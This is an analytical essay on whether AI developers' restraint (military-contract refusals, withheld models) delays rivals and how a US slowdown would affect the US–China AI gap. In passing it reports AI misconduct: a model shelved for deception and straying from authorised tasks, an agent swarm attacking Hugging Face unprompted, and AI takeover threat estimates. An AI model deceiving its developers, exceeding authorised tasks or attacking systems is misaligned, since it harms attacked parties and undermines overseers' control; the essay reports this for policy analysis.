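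The protest led Google to promise in June 2018 that it would not use AI for weapons or surveillance. The company dropped that promise less than seven years later, and its main competitors never adopted the same rule.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic was already supplying Claude to the American military when the two came into dispute in early 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), summarising a later court opinion, reports that the company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the dispute arose during talks over a $200 million contract, in which the Pentagon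 rejected any limits set by a private contractor. On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

Besides looking for another supplier, the government acted against Anthropic itself. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Built In quotes a post in which Hegseth barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a product on security grounds. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September.

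OpenAI provided a substitute almost immediately, announcing late on 27 February an agreement to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. By early May, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had also accepted "any lawful purpose" or similar terms, according to Fortune (2026). Google's managers told employees that the company "proudly" worked with the military, and this time they could point out that nearly all their competitors did too.

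The substitutes were close to Claude in ability, as tests of OpenAI's next model showed that spring. But replacing a model also means reconnecting software, testing it and retraining staff. The 180-day limit suggests officials thought this could take up to six months, and it may have taken longer. The Pentagon was apparently still removing Claude on 25 September, when Huamani (2026) covered the case in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

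The Pentagon could use the old model until it switched, as American forces reportedly did in the war with Iran, which began within days of the refusal. It had to pay for the switch, but there is no sign that it went without a capable model.

There is also no public evidence that the refusal delayed an autonomous weapon. Today's small drones do not need a large language model for guidance. Anthropic refused to permit uses that the Pentagon might want later, so any delay would come mostly in the future, when the other suppliers will be in place.

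### Two courts, two answers

The courts have disagreed about whether the government may punish a supplier for such a refusal. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the supply-chain label. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Tom's Hardware). In late August she ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally, finding that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Fortune, 2026). The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

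A second designation rested on a different law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchases, and went to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority accepted that officials could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018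 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

If Lin's reasoning prevails, a company that later refuses a military use risks losing a contract. If the appeals panel's reasoning prevails, the company also risks exclusion from the work of other military contractors, which would make most suppliers hesitate to refuse.

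The effect on contract terms so far is mixed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company's agreement included principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. That could count as a success for Anthropic, whose dispute had made both subjects prominent that week. But Altman said these principles were already part of American law and policy. A contract can contain them and still allow every lawful use, and the protection may change if the government changes the law or policy. Anthropic had wanted limits that would hold whatever the law allowed, and no other large supplier is known to have obtained them.

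### GPT-2, the first famous case of withholding

Companies have also withheld models from everyone, usually over fears of misuse. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It released a small version of the model and a paper on the method, but held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one on 5 November.

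Two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained their own copy of OpenAI's model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and released it on 22 August. They reported results similar to OpenAI's on most of the tests they ran. OpenAI therefore delayed public access to a model of this quality by about six months. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so it is unclear how much harm those months prevented.

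Withholding GPT-2 did not delay well-funded rivals, because they had the paper describing it. In August 2019 Nvidia announced a language model more than five times as large.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 influenced some people. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had tried to copy the model, planned to publish his version in the summer of 2019 but dropped the idea after talking to OpenAI. Gokaslan and Cohen heard the same arguments and published their copy anyway. OpenAI never released the parameters of GPT-3, its next model, though by then it was selling access and had a commercial reason to keep them private.

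### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The company argued that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the industry needed time to prepare. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, notes that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

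Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on the same simulated attack on a company network that it later used for Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It reached step 22 on average, compared with step 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

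OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed to catch up with Mythos Preview in about three weeks. On 30 April AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the same attack in two of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent on a set of expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

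That conclusion was premature, because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) says that Glasswing's partners had a much stronger version. On Epoch's combined scale for cyber skills, that version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The Mythos estimate is rough, with a 90 percent range of three to 13 months. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, AISI tested a newer version in May. It completed the company-network attack in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unbeaten simulation in three.

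| Model | Who could use it | Attempts that completed the 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | Testers, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The public, April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Glasswing partners, spring 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | The public, July 2026 | 1 of 10 |
| Best two publicly released closed models | The public, by summer 2026 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

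The last row comes from the July assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, updated in August, which doesn't name the models. Some may be Anthropic's own, since it released the slightly stronger Mythos 5 on 9 June. The public could therefore use a model as good as the restricted one, at least on this test, within about four months of the announcement.

Claims that China had caught up were also premature. In June, security researchers said that GLM-5.2 was on par with Mythos at some kinds of bug-finding, according to *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 similar to American models from four to seven months earlier, before Mythos. Aspen Digital quotes a similar view from XBOW, a company that builds automated hacking tools, that GLM-5.2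 would have been the next Mythos "if it had been released half a year earlier".

Both findings can be true because finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. Epoch notes that older and smaller models could already find many flaws. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Its clearest advance was in turning known flaws into working attacks, and Chinese models remained well behind at that through the summer.

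Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, six and a half months after Mythos Preview and four and a half months after Mythos 5, and released its parameters in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it and Mythos 5 did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences.

### What the restriction bought

The restriction cannot have delayed OpenAI, which must have been training GPT-5.5 well before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It may have slowed Chinese developers a little, because they couldn't distil the model. They took six and a half months to reach this level, which is within the four to seven months that AISI had measured for earlier models and suggests that the restriction didn't slow them a lot. These dates are consistent with a delay of a month or two or with no delay.

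Would-be attackers were delayed longer, because they had no unrestricted model of this quality until Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters came out, about seven months after the announcement. But most of that delay would have occurred even if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone with safeguards in place, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. Keeping Mythos Preview from ordinary customers added as little as three weeks if GPT-5.5 was good enough for an attacker's purposes, and as much as four months if it wasn't.

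Defenders used the time to find flaws. Epoch found that 21 large organisations disclosed 142 percent more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262 percent more in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Some of the increase was due to Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in free use rather than to Mythos's skill. Anthropic later wrote that the bottleneck had become checking, disclosing and patching the flaws. A few extra weeks help defenders less when they cannot fix the flaws they have already found.

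Other developers copied parts of Anthropic's approach. OpenAI funded its own security programme, Daybreak, but still sold GPT-5.5 widely. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Moonshot said it had deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. This is the best sign of restraint by a Chinese developer in these cases, though Moonshot may have been responding more to general alarm about AI hacking than to Anthropic's example. The reduction also achieved little, because the weakened model still matched Mythos 5.

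### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved the model, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

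OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers waited about a month longer than planned for a better model, and they could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Cancelling the earlier launch probably gave rivals slightly more time to catch up, and denied them a model to distil for a few weeks. There is no evidence that any of them slowed down. OpenAI has since said that its stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases. If it keeps to them, they may cause more delay than the cancelled launch did.

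### Does a refusal only change the supplier?

Kraus argues that military AI looks inevitable from a distance. Google's algorithms reached Afghanistan despite protests, and Microsoft and Amazon were glad to replace Google. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Google was one of the companies that accepted them. Buyers of armed drones likewise turned to China when the United States refused to sell to them.

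People who think refusals matter can answer that switching suppliers takes time and that other companies may adopt the same terms. The Pentagon's behaviour supports the second point. Lin observed that it could have let the contract go if it had thought Claude was easy to replace and Anthropic's terms were harmless. Instead it made an example of the company, as though other suppliers might otherwise ask for the same limits.

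| Restraint | First substitute | Interval | Quality of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google says it will leave Maven, June 2018 | Microsoft already involved; Anduril by March 2019 | None to 9 months | No public comparison |
| OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2, February 2019 | Copy by two graduates, August 2019 | 6 months | Similar on most of its makers' tests |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, 26 February 2026 | OpenAI, 27 February 2026 | 1 day | Similar ability, but up to 6 months or more to switch |
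| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | GPT-5.5, by 30 April 2026 | About 3 weeks | Close to the early version, weaker than the partners' version |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Its own GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | About 2 months | A newer model |

The dates mostly support Kraus when the buyer is an army. Both times, the Pentagon had a willing replacement before it lost the use of the original product, so the refusals inconvenienced it more than they delayed it. The argument that refusals set terms has less support. Google's rule bound only Google and then lapsed, and the Pentagon's other suppliers accepted the language that Anthropic had rejected. The argument could still gain support if Anthropic wins in court or Congress writes similar limits into law.

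Withholding a model from the public caused a longer delay, from a few weeks to about six months. It mainly slowed people who could not train such a model themselves, while well-funded developers followed their own schedules. This fits the simple model of delay described at the start, in which a follower whose own work is nearly finished is not delayed when the leader waits.

These cases can't support a general rule. In the four cases other than GPT-6.1 Astra, another supplier or developer provided a substitute. Even if those four were a random sample, that result would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with no substitute appearing in about half of all such cases. They are far from random, because all four attracted publicity and they involve three American companies, each with strong competitors close behind. If a company quietly turned down a military project and its customer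 then gave up, the case would never have made the news.

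## Projections of the US–China gap if American developers slowed down

No government has deliberately slowed its frontier AI developers, so nobody has seen how rivals would respond. Since the summer of 2026, several leaders of American AI companies have argued for slower progress, and researchers have tried to project how far ahead of China the United States would be after a slowdown. When one American company withheld a model, Chinese developers could still learn from its competitors' models, but they would have fewer new models to learn from if every American developer slowed down.

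### From an open letter to a White House accord

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, they claimed that their companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would pose serious risks. They wanted the option to slow down but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

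Amodei went further in September. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the risks of capable ones. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

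Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Anthropic's position gives it mixed incentives, because the leader has the most to lose by slowing down alone but may keep its lead if everyone slows down together.

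Opponents replied within days. House Speaker Johnson rejected a moratorium, and President Trump posted repeatedly on social media about winning. Leavy (2026) took Trump's side in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The public was more sympathetic to a slowdown. In an early October AP-NORC poll quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly.

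In September the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), it also issued the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocates industry-wide measures similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators. Outside evaluation doesn't slow AI development by itself, so officials can support it and still reject a moratorium.

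The hotline suggests that Beijing is willing to exchange information about accidents, which is much easier than agreeing to build more slowly. *America First* notes that Chinese leaders have publicly opposed "new historical injustices" in AI. They would probably apply that phrase to any agreement that preserved the American lead.

### What Anthropic does alone

In his November essay, Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI with little human involvement), and a slower pace at the frontier. Most of the proposals in the two essays depend on someone other than Anthropic.

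| Measure | Who must act | Direct effect on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, which has started | None, but outsiders can check other promises |
| Common standards and limits on progress | Companies in democracies, with government help for some steps | Slows the American frontier |
| Coordination with China | Both governments | Could slow both countries |
| Export controls on chips | US government | Slows China |

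Anthropic also says it has taken first steps towards following the legislative framework voluntarily and hopes to formalise them. But its clearest unilateral commitment, the evaluators, involves no waiting, so d is zero in the time-bought formula and the commitment buys no time. It could still make a later slowdown easier to arrange, because competitors are more likely to believe a promise that outsiders can check.

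### Whether an extra year would help

Amodei thinks an extra year or two would matter because developers could study current models, which he calls a gold mine of insight into what goes wrong. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives an example in which, at full speed, 18 months pass between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An extra year would lengthen that period by two-thirds. In the same example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent if regulators limited risk while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed and the difficulty of alignment, so these numbers only illustrate how a year could matter.

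Developers might get much of the benefit of slowing down without doing so. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. Taking extra compute for safety from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, while taking it from capability research delays them. If the probability of a catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, taking the compute from customers early on reduces it to 51 percent, and if it is 25 percent, to 14 percent. Under the best rule Gan tested, also cutting capability research lowers these probabilities by no more than one further percentage point.

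This result weakens the argument that safety requires delay, and a company that served fewer customers would not give China time to catch up. But the model limits in advance how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it is of little use for judging a pause of several years. It also depends on assumptions about how quickly compute turns into safety knowledge, and nobody has measured that rate well.

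### How compute becomes research speed

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October, accepts the safety argument for slowing down and argues that the United States could do so and still stay ahead of China. His reason is that the main US advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which matters more than its lead of a few months in research.

His argument begins with the setbacks caused by going too fast. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. If a steadier pace prevented such setbacks, it might be only a little slower overall. The weeks or months saved could offset a mild slowdown, but would not make up for a year's halt.

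The next step is to convert compute into research speed. More chips let a company run more experiments at once and use more AI models as researchers, but speed doesn't rise in proportion because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart and could therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. These estimates fit a rule that speed grows with the square root of compute, so doubling the speed takes four times as many chips. The table applies this rule to an American company that uses only part of its compute for research, while its Chinese counterpart uses all of its compute.

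| Share of American company's compute used for research | Research compute relative to Chinese company | Research speed relative to Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 57% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 29% | 1 | 1 |
| 15% | 0.5 | 0.7 |

An American company could thus match its counterpart's speed with less than a third of its own compute and spend the rest on safety, security and customers. The last row corresponds to a cap proposed by Larsen and Dean (2026) in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want companies to publish audited figures on their compute use and to limit the share that improves capabilities. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by about a year. Under the square-root rule, a company subject to the cap would work more slowly than a Chinese company that used all its chips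 for research, but Chinese companies also have customers to serve, so the real difference would be smaller.

Parrack's final step compares how much AI each country could deploy. With about nine units of compute for every one in China, the United States could run about nine times as many copies of an equally good model, including AI workers defending computer networks. If China put half its compute into research and the United States spent only the same amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. If three American companies each matched China's entire research effort, the United States would still have 15 times as much left. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that China can concentrate enough compute to train a few competitive models, but that its smaller total limits how many it can train at once and how widely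 it can deploy them.

The estimates of compute are rough. *America and China*, a November essay in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, estimates that the United States has about seven times China's compute, which would reduce the ratio from 17 to 13. The gap between individual companies depends on which ones are compared. Epoch AI reports that in one year Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

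More copies also don't always make up for a weaker model. In the tests on Chrome, Kimi K3 never turned a known flaw into full control of the program, and running nine times as many copies might not have changed that. And an army can't use nine times as many AI workers until it has connected them to its data and weapons.

Parrack's argument is mainly about how far a slowdown would set the United States back. Extra American chips do not delay Chinese developers, but they could help American companies catch up. If China got three months ahead and American research then ran 1.9 times as fast as China's, the United States would catch up in a little over three months.

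### Pooled chips, leaky controls and a lost lead

Parrack considers three ways this reasoning might fail. One is that Beijing could make its companies pool their chips while American companies remained separate. Amodei acknowledges that some cooperation among American companies is legally difficult and needs government support. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China's total number of chips matters less than whether it can give one developer enough to match the best American models. It judged that China had enough to match a cluster of about 100,000 chips, and perhaps clusters several times larger. But if the trend continues, training one frontier model could take millions of chips by 2030, which would be much harder for China to match.

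Pooling China's compute into a single national project would be a more serious problem if the United States had slowed down. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, an American company with a quarter of the US total has 2.25 times as much as all of China. At full speed, it would do research about 1.5 times as fast as the Chinese project. Under a 15 percent cap, it would have a third as much research compute as that project and work at less than 60 percent of its speed. These figures assume that China stopped serving AI customers altogether and lost no time combining different kinds of chips. A government that feared losing the race might accept the loss of AI services, but a government order would not remove the delay from combining chips.

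The compute advantage also depends on export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow China and that smuggling has already undermined them. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* reports that Nvidia's H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C, which it describes as China's best chip. The American government has been willing to sell the H200 to China, and large sales could reduce the American advantage even without smuggling.

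Congress has considered several bills to tighten the rules, including the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that their AI chips stay in authorised places. The American Action Forum also lists the Remote Access Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that with mediocre enforcement China might make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, while strict controls that also covered manufacturing equipment and components could delay this until the late 2030s. That delay of several years would be much longer than most projections for a slowdown in American research.

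Researchers disagree about whether controls speed up the Chinese chip industry. One Asia Society essay disputes that they have backfired and argues that people who say so overstate the pace and quality of Chinese substitutes. Brookings, which is more sceptical of controls, says Zhipu built GLM-5 entirely on Chinese chips and that the model coded about as well as American products. Both can be right, because one good model shows that Chinese chips are usable, but not that China can make enough of them to train and run many such models.

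The third danger is that the United States might slow down for too long and fall behind by accident. Chris Brose, president of the weapons company Anduril, thinks such a loss could be permanent because better AI helps build still better AI, which might make it "impossible for you to ever catch up" (Thiessen 2026, *The AI danger that matters most?*). Anduril sells AI-driven weapons to the American military and would benefit if the government accepted this argument, but the mechanism is plausible. The United States could fall behind despite its advantage in compute. If newer Chinese models made research twice as fast as older American ones did, that would outweigh the 1.9-fold speed advantage American companies get from their chips.

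The risk therefore depends on how soon the United States would notice China's progress. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. This resembles York's plan for the hydrogen bomb, in which American work would restart at the first clear sign of Soviet progress. Officials can test the models Chinese companies release, but they may not see a model that a company keeps for its own research, the kind Brose's argument concerns.

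### Homegrown and American-derived progress

The effect of an American slowdown on China's lag depends on how much Chinese progress is homegrown and how much derives from the United States, a distinction tilmanr and Schaeffer draw. Besides smuggled chips, distillation and espionage, they count three less obvious American contributions: Chinese companies buy training environments for reinforcement learning, hire researchers who return from the United States, and use American models to help with their own work.

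A slowdown would affect these channels differently. The judgements in the table are rough.

| American contribution | Effect of slower American development | What else could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | No new abilities to distil, but existing models remain available | Blocking accounts, delaying releases |
| Theft of models and methods | Less that is new to steal | Better security |
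| Help from American models | Existing models go on helping | Restricting access |
| Training environments | Little, if sellers stay in business | Limits on sales |
| Returning researchers | They bring less new knowledge | Better offers to stay |
| Smuggled chips | None | Stricter enforcement |

A slowdown could therefore remove only part of the Chinese progress that derives from American work. tilmanr and Schaeffer pay particular attention to distillation because it may contribute a lot and American companies could act against it. If the lag grows after the recent crackdown, that may help show how important distillation is, though researchers would have to separate its effect from the other causes Ahmed cites.

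The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies currently rely on distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. China would therefore be progressing at between one-third and two-thirds of the current pace. This estimate is the forecasters' judgement, not a measurement, but it can serve as a starting point for a calculation.

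### A year or two in the formula

Suppose the United States would reach a new capability in month 12 at full speed, and China would match it 6 months later, in month 18. If a US halt cut China's current pace by a fifth, China would need 22.5 months instead of 18. If it cut the pace by half, in line with the AI Futures Project's estimate, China would need 36 months. These are the independent dates, T, in the formula for time bought. The illustrative table uses the two waits Amodei mentions, one year and two years.

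| Chinese pace lost | American wait (months) | China's date, no slowdown | China's date, with slowdown | Time bought (months) | United States ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 18 | 22.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 months behind |
| 20% | 24 | 18 | 22.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 months behind |
| 50% | 12 | 18 | 30 | 12 | 6 months ahead |
| 50% | 24 | 18 | 36 | 18 | Level |

If China depends little on American models, a one-year halt by American developers delays China by less than five months, and the United States loses its lead. If China depends heavily on them, the same halt delays it by a full year, and the United States keeps its lead.

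The last row makes the halt look better for the United States than it would seem at the time, because China would catch up with the halted American frontier in month 12 and stay ahead until month 36. A government that refused to be overtaken even temporarily would have to resume work after 12 months, or after 7.5 months in the low-dependence case. These limits are close to the AI Futures Project's conclusion that domestic pacing can gain "at most a year or so", whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

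Most proposals would slow American development without halting it, which delays China less than a halt would. Suppose the United States ran at half speed for two years and reached the capability in month 24, the same month as after a one-year halt. Chinese companies could copy each new American model released during those two years. If the half of their progress that depended on American models also slowed by half, they would move at three-quarters of their current pace and reach the capability in month 24 as well. The slowdown would delay China by 6 months instead of 12, and the American lead would be gone.

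As a partial remedy, *America First* suggests slowing public releases more than internal progress. Chinese companies would then have fewer new models to distil, and American companies would keep their lead. But this would not address Amodei's worry about AI that speeds up research inside the companies, and it would work only if American companies kept their models from being stolen.

Security may matter as much as speed. Harjas (2026) reports in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a cybersecurity startup broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employee accounts. The intrusion was a demonstration, but a hostile government could use similar access to steal research. A slowdown that gave companies time to improve their security could therefore leave them further ahead than a sprint would, as Parrack and the AI Futures Project both argue.

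### Chip controls alongside a slowdown

Export controls mostly reduce the homegrown part of Chinese progress, including research that would continue if American companies stopped, so they can make a slowdown more effective. In the low-dependence case, four-fifths of China's pace is homegrown. If stricter controls removed a quarter of that part, China would reach the capability in month 22.5 with American companies at full speed, or in month 30 if those companies waited a year. The slowdown would therefore delay China by 7.5 months, compared with 4.5 months without the stricter controls, and the United States would finish 6 months ahead.

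This helps explain why Amodei wants to keep export controls while seeking an agreement with China. Anthropic argues the controls have been "incredibly successful" and that Chinese companies have stayed close only through talent, loopholes and distillation. But combining controls with a slowdown could make cooperation harder, because Beijing has less reason to see a slowdown as a gesture of goodwill if Washington is also tightening controls.

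The timing of chip controls also matters, because Chinese companies would keep the chips they already owned. If enforcement began only once China had almost caught up, the controls would do little to help the United States during its slowdown.

### The case that a slowdown buys little

There is good evidence of independent Chinese research to support doubts that an American slowdown would delay China. CEPA expects China to reach advanced AI "probably within a handful of years" whatever the United States does. It notes that DeepSeek's founder studied entirely at a Chinese university and deliberately recruited homegrown researchers. Z.ai's rapid improvement of GLM-5.3 without a new base model and Meituan's use of Chinese chips also suggest that much of China's progress would continue. According to Epoch AI, companies with less compute can partly compensate by using it more efficiently, as DeepSeek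 did.

These examples make it unsafe to assume that halting American work would halve China's pace, but they don't establish how much China depends on that work. A team educated in China can still learn from American models, and DeepSeek released R1 after OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked. CEPA's "handful of years" is also consistent with a delay of one year.

Faster AI-driven research could shorten the delay even if China depends heavily on American developers today. In the earlier example, China works at half its current pace after an American halt and reaches the capability in month 36. If AI let it double that pace from month 12, it would get there in month 24. A one-year American halt would then buy 6 months instead of 12, and the two countries would reach the capability together. China might achieve this speedup even during an American halt by using existing open-weight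 models to do research, though scarce chips would limit how many of these models it could run.

Domestic competition is the biggest problem for a company that acts alone. If Anthropic stopped for a year, an American rival might reach the same capability in month 13, one month after Anthropic would have. China could copy the rival and reach it six months later, in month 19, so Anthropic's pause would delay China by only one month. The three-week gap between Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 suggests that a one-month gap is realistic, at least on some tests.

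In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) responds to a post by the blogger Scott Alexander against unilateral pauses. Irving thinks a company should consider pausing on its own and resuming training if others don't follow. The company would define the pause itself, without first negotiating rules with competitors, and move staff to alignment and products. Irving argues that a conditional promise to pause isn't necessarily easier to obtain than a pause, since a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about other companies' behaviour.

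The condition limits the company's loss if the attempt fails, but it does not show that competitors would follow. Altman's and Musk's favourable replies are some encouragement, but agreeing with an essay commits them to nothing. Competitors did not widely adopt Google's promise not to build weapons or Anthropic's limits on military use, although doing so would have meant losing contracts, not slowing the whole industry. A national rule would avoid this problem by binding every American company at once.

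Some safety measures would cause much less delay than any of these scenarios. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. That argument is reasonable for testing and evaluators, but it doesn't apply to a year-long halt, which could use up the whole American lead.

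### Restraint and the risk of preventive war

Even if restraint did not delay China, it could still be valuable by making a preventive attack less likely. A state that expects to be much weaker later may choose to fight now. Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor was a limited strike of this kind. If Chinese leaders believed, as Brose does, that a lead in self-improving AI could become permanent, they might consider sabotaging or attacking American data centres before the lead grew too large. American leaders could reason the same way about a Chinese lead.

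Restraint might help by removing a government's reason to attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government rates the harm from permanent inferiority at 100 and the harm from launching an attack at 30, and is certain the attack would work. It has a reason to attack if it thinks the chance of a decisive American breakthrough is above 30 percent. If visible restraint lowers its estimate from 40 to 20 percent, it no longer has that reason, even if its own AI programme arrives on the same date.

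This works only if the rival believes in the restraint. Nixon's public renunciation of biological weapons did not reassure Soviet officials who suspected a secret American programme. Audited compute figures and embedded evaluators could provide better evidence, though China may distrust auditors chosen by American companies. A hotline would help in a narrower way, by letting Washington explain that an AI-driven intrusion was an accident before Beijing treated it as an attack.

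Demonstrating restraint can conflict with keeping a lead. If American companies paused but kept nine times China's compute ready for use, they could resume overnight. This would protect the United States against falling behind but offer China little reassurance. Using the chips to serve customers would leave the same problem, because companies could later switch them back. The AI Futures Project warns that compute held back under an international agreement could allow very rapid progress if the agreement collapsed. To reassure China, a slowdown would need limits that were hard to reverse, which would also make it harder for the United States to recover if China pulled ahead.
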